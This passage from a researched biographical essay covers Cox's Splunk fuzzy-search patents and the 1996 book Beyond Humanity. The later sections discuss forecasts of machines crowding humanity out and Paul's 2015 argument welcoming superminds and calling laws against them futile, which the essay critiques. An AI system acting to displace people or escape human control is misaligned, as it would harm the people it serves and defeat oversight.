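The twelve patents should not be counted as twelve separate inventions, because the inventors filed the first two applications on the same day and at least one later patent continues the first. *Identifying Correlations Between Log Data and Network Packet Data* (Cormier, Thackrey and Cox, 2017), the published application for patent 10,268,652, reuses the description of fuzzy searching. But the application's claims concern finding related events in logs and network traffic, and none requires a fuzzy set, so counting it as a fuzzy-logic patent would be misleading.

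The first patent and this later application both confirm Splunk's ownership. The arrangement with Scianta Analytics was unusual because Scianta claimed copyright in the Extreme Search software while Splunk owned the patent.

### Extreme Search in use

The patented method reached customers. Scianta states on Splunkbase that patent 9,087,090 covers portions of Extreme Search, and Splunk's *Extreme search commands* lists commands that the inventors named, such as "xsWhere". According to Splunk, the 3.2 series of Enterprise Security used the method in eight searches for suspicious activity and ten dashboard indicators. The indicators were on by default, but customers had to turn on the searches.

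Splunk's *An Extreme search example* explains how the company converted one of these searches. The original looked for more than six failed logins from one source within an hour, followed by a success. The new version looked for a number of failures "above medium". The initial context ran from 0 to 10, with six at the upper end of "medium", so at first the two searches had about the same cut-off. An hourly report then added new data to the context, using twice the median number of failures as the maximum. If the proportions stayed the same, the search would eventually raise an alert at about 24 failures on a network with a median of 20.

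Using the median stops a few extreme values from stretching the scale, but a long attack from many sources could raise the median and so look normal. If the number of failures varies widely between ordinary users, many of them will exceed a limit only a fifth above the median. The search has just one fuzzy term, so it doesn't show how well the patent's averaging works.

No published comparison has turned up to show whether the new thresholds caught more attacks or raised fewer false alarms than fixed ones, and the patent contains no such measurements. Scianta advertised that customers could adapt Enterprise Security "in hours instead of weeks" but gave no data. Splunkbase records 3,989 downloads of the helper app and a perfect score from four ratings. These figures show some interest in the app but don't measure detection.

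Splunk replaced Extreme Search with the Machine Learning Toolkit in version 6.0, calling the toolkit "better suited" to threat detection, again without publishing test results. It still publishes a guide to converting old Extreme Search queries. The replacement for the login search fits a bell curve to past failures and rates new counts by how unlikely they are. In the guide's example, "high" covers probabilities from 0.05 down to 0.01, and anything rarer is "extreme". Users can therefore still search with words like Cox's, but the words now stand for probabilities, which he carefully distinguished from degrees of membership in 1992.

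## How Cox came to co-write Beyond Humanity, and what it argues

Cox wrote *Beyond Humanity* with a man best known for drawing and studying dinosaurs. Unlike Cox's handbooks and patents, which describe tools that help people set prices or search logs, the book is about machines that would make those people obsolete.

### Gregory Paul

Gregory S. Paul, born in Washington, D.C., in 1954, is a freelance researcher and illustrator. According to the wiki article *Gregory S. Paul*, he helped create the modern image of dinosaurs in the 1970s by drawing them as active and warm-blooded, and the small ones as feathered. From 1977 to 1984 he worked informally for the palaeontologist Robert Bakker at Johns Hopkins University. He has no degree in palaeontology, but he has written or co-written more than 30 scientific papers and named several dinosaurs, including *Giraffatitan*. Other palaeontologists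 have rejected some of his names. By the time he worked with Cox, he had published *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World* (1988) and, according to the biography *Gregory Paul* on the website Edge, been credited on screen as a dinosaur specialist on *Jurassic Park*.

Paul also writes about religion, usually as a critic. In a 2007 article he argued that the number of children who die young counts against the existence of a good creator. This interest may explain why the publisher of *Beyond Humanity* advertised an "often irreverent" look at the future of religion and suggested that shops shelve the book under religion as well as computing. Cox isn't known to have written about religion elsewhere, so that part of the book was more likely Paul's. But this is only a guess, because Paul's known articles on the subject appeared about a decade after the book.

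### How the book came about

The publisher's announcement and the short biographies of Cox and Paul don't explain how the two men met, whose idea the book was or who wrote which parts. If they told the story anywhere, it was probably in the preface or acknowledgements.

The most useful clue is that Cox had already written for Charles River Media, the publisher of *Beyond Humanity*. The French bookseller Eyrolles lists the firm as the publisher of his business book of October 1995, a year before *Beyond Humanity*. The ISBNs confirm the connection, because both begin with the same publisher's prefix, 1-886801. The next two digits, which identify the title, are 01 for the business book and 21 for *Beyond Humanity*. Publishers often assign these numbers in order, so Cox was probably one of the firm's first authors. Paul's *Predatory Dinosaurs* had come from Simon & Schuster, a much larger company.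 Cox may therefore have brought the project to Charles River Media, or an editor there may have introduced him to Paul.

Paul's name comes first on the book, although alphabetical order would put Cox first. Perhaps Paul wrote more of it, or perhaps the publisher thought his connection to *Jurassic Park* would sell more copies than Cox's work on fuzzy logic.

The book also seems to have changed during production. Goodreads lists *Beyond Humanity: Cyberdescendants and Virtual Extinction* as a 300-page hardcover, with "3/96" at the end of the blurb. The Books.org blurb also includes "Pub: 3/96", but the listing gives the publication date as 15 October 1996. Open Library's record for *Beyond humanity* (1996) gives 487 pages, and the first edition was a paperback. The simplest explanation is that the publisher announced a shorter book for March 1996, then released a longer one about seven months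 late, with "future minds" replacing "virtual extinction" in the subtitle. If so, Cox and Paul had probably agreed to write it by the time the business book came out. The reason for the new subtitle is unknown.

Cox had some interest of his own in the subject. His Everand biography calls him a futurist concerned with "the redefinition of the machine mind" and mentions his talks and writing on emergent intelligence. But the biography was probably written after 2002, so his interest could have begun with the book.

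In the press release that Enigl forwarded, the publisher introduced "two best selling authors from very different backgrounds" and said that the book combined the knowledge of an evolutionary biologist and a computer scientist. The combination suited a book about machines as the next stage of evolution, but the forecast also depended on neuroscience and nanotechnology, and neither author was known for work in those fields.

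### From a physical mind to a machine successor

In a passage from chapter 1 that the publisher quoted, Paul and Cox started their argument from the claim that the human mind is "exclusively natural and physical" in origin and nature. They inferred that people can come to know its fundamental processes and replicate them "for the purposes of personal immortality". This is mostly a philosophical claim about minds, but the mention of immortality also implies a value judgment, that living on in a machine would be worth having.

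Even if the mind is physical, it doesn't follow that anyone can copy it. A thunderstorm is physical too, but nobody can reproduce yesterday's storm molecule by molecule. A machine might also do everything a brain does without feeling anything, unless consciousness depends only on what the brain does and not on what it is made of. In *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?*, Paul (2015) said he was presuming that conscious minds can run on materials other than the "neurological meat" in our heads.

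A common defense of the assumption appears in Charles Rubin's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), an essay in the magazine *The New Atlantis*. Rubin was critical of this defense, which he thought Paul and Cox shared with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The argument is that we infer that other people are conscious from how they behave, so if a machine responded just as a person would, we would have the same evidence that it was conscious. The defense has some force, but we also know that other people have brains like our own, which is evidence we wouldn't have for a computer.

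Paul and Cox expected computing power, neuroscience and nanotechnology to combine and produce the most significant evolutionary developments "since the origin of life itself". In Rubin's account, computers keep getting faster and cheaper until they match the brain's capacity. Brain imaging lets scientists map a brain synapse by synapse and duplicate it in hardware and software. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, then lets the new minds rebuild the world around them.

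This gives people two routes to a machine mind, designing one or copying one from a brain. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already argued that designing intelligence from scratch might prove to be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, so computers could reach the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Copying a brain could avoid that problem, because the copier would not have to understand how the whole mind works. But it would need extremely detailed scans and good models of the brain's parts, so slow progress in neuroscience would delay this route much more than the other.

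Paul and Cox presented these technologies as part of a history of evolution. According to a synopsis on AbeBooks, Darwin recognized evolutionary change as the driving force of the universe but failed to see how much, or how soon, the evolution of science and technology would alter our minds. The comparison conveys how large a change they expected, but it is weaker as evidence that the change will happen. Animals evolve because they reproduce with variations and some leave more offspring than others. Machines have so far changed mainly because people redesigned them and bought the better ones. To crowd people out as a rival species might, machines would have to get resources and reproduce without depending on human buyers.

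Earlier writers had tried to fill this gap. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, describes stories and essays in which machines repair, reproduce and redesign themselves. Self-design matters most for the speed of the change, because a machine that improves its own design does not have to wait for chance mutations or human engineers. The idea that machines would succeed us was already old by 1996. Paul and Cox added the argument that three existing fields were about to make it happen.

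### The forecast

According to its publisher, the book predicts that "cyber-intelligence" will replace human intelligence, probably within the lifetimes of many people alive in 1996. The publisher gave no year, but a baby born in 1996 who lives to 80 will die in 2076, so the prediction could come true even if the change takes most of a century.

Moravec's forecast was more specific than the broad prediction that Charles River Media advertised, which made it more informative but also more likely to be wrong. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he expected robots to surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years, or around 2045. In his view, the best robots of the time had only the intelligence of insects. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, with the first running from 2000 to 2010. Readers could check the forecast against these dates, and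 it was already behind by 2010, when no such robot was in mass production.

In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The babies of 1996 would then be about 31, so Paul and Cox's timing would be, if anything, cautious. In the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. If they are right, machines could outperform people at many tasks long before they replace them in running companies and governments. Even the faster forecast supports only part of the book's prediction, because better AI would not show that anyone can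 copy a human mind.

### Mind uploading

Beyond Humanity presented mind uploading, the proposed copying of a human mind from a brain into a machine, as a way for people to continue to exist. The publisher wrote of brains "down loaded into receptacles" and of an "ultimate Internet" in which human consciousness mixes directly with computer systems. In a passage that Rubin quoted, Paul and Cox predicted that "a better and more competitive organism" would crowd us out of our place on Earth. They added that this would end only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form".

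That reassurance depends on three claims: that scientists could make the copy, that the copy would be the same person, and that people would value life as software enough to accept losing their bodies. The first is a technical question, but no scan can settle the second. Someone could accept that uploading will work and still think that humanity had died out, leaving only accurate records of the people who had lived.

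The prediction about machines can also come true without uploading. If designed machines arrive first, they could displace people decades before anyone can copy a brain, and those who died in between would have no way to live on. The book's promise of immortality therefore depends on whether both technologies arrive and in what order.

### A warning or a welcome?

The publisher compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides, and to *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler's book on the strain of rapid change. Those comparisons suggest a warning, but the press release was also optimistic, with a promise of machines "better than humans" and talk of personal immortality.

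The passages that Rubin quoted also suggest that the book mostly welcomes what it predicts. Paul and Cox wrote, "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma." If suffering and death are the problem, a machine body that avoids both looks like the solution. The word "better" is a judgment, and so is the assurance that the outcome would not be the end of humanity. Their remark about a more competitive organism is weaker evidence, because it is a prediction that someone who dreaded the outcome could also have written.

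Rubin went further, calling Paul, Cox, Moravec and Kurzweil "extinctionists" and accusing them of "wholehearted advocacy" of the end of humanity. The label is harsh for people who thought that uploading would let human minds survive. Rubin also quoted only two passages from *Beyond Humanity* and took most of his evidence from Moravec and Kurzweil. Moravec, for example, said that he resented his bodily drives and that everything in a person except the pattern of mental and bodily activity "is jelly". These quotations can't show how far Cox agreed with him.

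Such enthusiasm was not new either. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, some earlier writers saw machine successors as a way to extend humanity's reach beyond our extinction. Others imagined cooperation, as John W. Campbell did in *The Last Evolution*, where he combined human creativity with machine logic.

### Rubin's objections

Rubin asked whether the promised future would be good for us if it came. He did not try to prove that the technology would fail, because he thought the enthusiasts and their critics were both speculating about whether it would.

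Rubin's main objection concerned identity. Moravec held that a person survives if the pattern survives, since our bodies change throughout life anyway. Rubin replied that the body is part of who we are, and that its changes also alter our desires and duties. An uploaded mind would think much faster, forget nothing and have different senses. He compared the upload to an adult, and the original person to a baby in an old photograph whom the adult cannot remember being. Uploading, which the enthusiasts called immortality, might therefore be the death of the self.

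The comparison with a baby doesn't quite support that conclusion. Nobody thinks a baby dies by growing up, even if the adult remembers very little of infancy. An upload could also begin as a close copy, with ordinary human speed and memory, and then change slowly. If gradual change is the only problem, uploading may be no worse than forty years of ordinary life.

Copying raises a harder problem. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain at noon without harming her and starts running the copy, and she dies at one o'clock. The copy remembers her life up to noon and may sincerely claim to be her. But at half past twelve she would have little reason to feel relaxed about dying, because she and the copy are already having different experiences and hers are about to stop. Michael Bess similarly argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that the self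 would be left behind in the scanning machine. A defender of uploading could answer that she and the copy are equally the woman who existed before noon, or that replacing the brain piece by piece would avoid making a second person. Those are serious replies, but they need an argument about identity beyond the claim that minds are physical.

Rubin also doubted we could judge whether the machines' world would be better than ours. Our distant lemur-like ancestors could not have imagined a good human life, and he thought the gap between us and our machine successors would be wider. We can't assume they would share our compassion or curiosity, or want to bring back the dead. He anticipated the reply that they might inherit something from us, as people carry traces of older brains. But those traces remain because evolution builds on what is there, whereas minds that design themselves could discard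 whatever they disliked.

Rubin's last objection was that although species do disappear, evolution gives us no duty to accept our own extinction or help it along. If machines turn out to be stronger competitors, people can still resist them, as the characters in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* did by destroying most of their machines. The reasoning is sound, because predicting who will win doesn't settle whose side to take. But it counts against *Beyond Humanity* only if Paul and Cox claimed such a duty, and neither passage Rubin quoted makes that claim. His objection is stronger against the general idea that evolution makes our replacement acceptable.

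### Paul's case in 2015

Paul came close to that idea in his 2015 essay for Edge's annual question about machines that think. He called artificial superminds "a good idea" and described human beings as severely limited and badly designed. He wrote that diseases had killed about half of the roughly 100 billion children ever born, and that people were gravely damaging the planet. He argued that trying to preserve our species much as it is would go against an evolutionary process in which species come and go.

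Rubin's reply applies to the last of these points. Species came and went before medicine existed, and Paul evidently did not think this made the deaths of children acceptable. Paul's better argument is that successors with conscious minds would matter too. That would be a reason to treat them well and perhaps to create them, but not by itself a reason for existing people to give way to them.

Paul also thought the debate would make little difference. He observed that nobody could build a working airplane in 1901, and now people can build one in a garage. He expected thinking machines to become similarly easy to make, so laws against them would be futile. But governments still license pilots and inspect aircraft, including homemade ones, so the example is better evidence that a technology can spread widely than that nobody can control it.

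He told readers not to fear enslavement, because people would be too inefficient for smart robots to bother exploiting. That offers little reassurance, since machines with no use for human workers might still want the land and energy that keep people alive. Rubin had suggested that "prey" might be a more likely word than "parent" for the species that the machines replaced. Paul answered that people should join the machines by uploading themselves, which would also relieve the biosphere of billions of human bodies. Uploading again raises the question of identity, which he did not discuss in the essay.

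None of this is evidence of what Cox thought in 2015. No comparable later statement by him has turned up, and his known work that year was on log-search patents for Splunk. But he has not distanced himself from the book. In his Blurb profile, written when he was about seventy, he named it and none of his other books.

### Reception and the missing awards

In that profile Cox called *Beyond Humanity* "multiple award-winning", but he didn't name an award or give a year. No independent record of one has turned up, and neither the library record nor the booksellers' descriptions mention any, although booksellers would be likely to advertise a prize. The publisher issued the press release when the book had only just come out, too early to list later awards. Some small prizes of the 1990s may have left no trace online, so the claim could be true, but without the name of an award there isn't enough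 evidence to repeat it as fact.

The praise in the press release is also weak evidence of the book's reception. It came from Lee Kent Hempfling, head of the company Neutronics Technologies, who promised to refer to the book "many times". The Goodreads entry under the earlier subtitle has 13 ratings, which average about 3.8 out of 5, and no written reviews. Neither Edge nor the wiki article lists the book among Paul's main works.

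Rubin's essay is the most substantial response found so far. He placed a passage from *Beyond Humanity* at the top, directly below one from Moravec's much better-known *Mind Children*, so at least one serious critic thought the book stated the position clearly enough to represent it.
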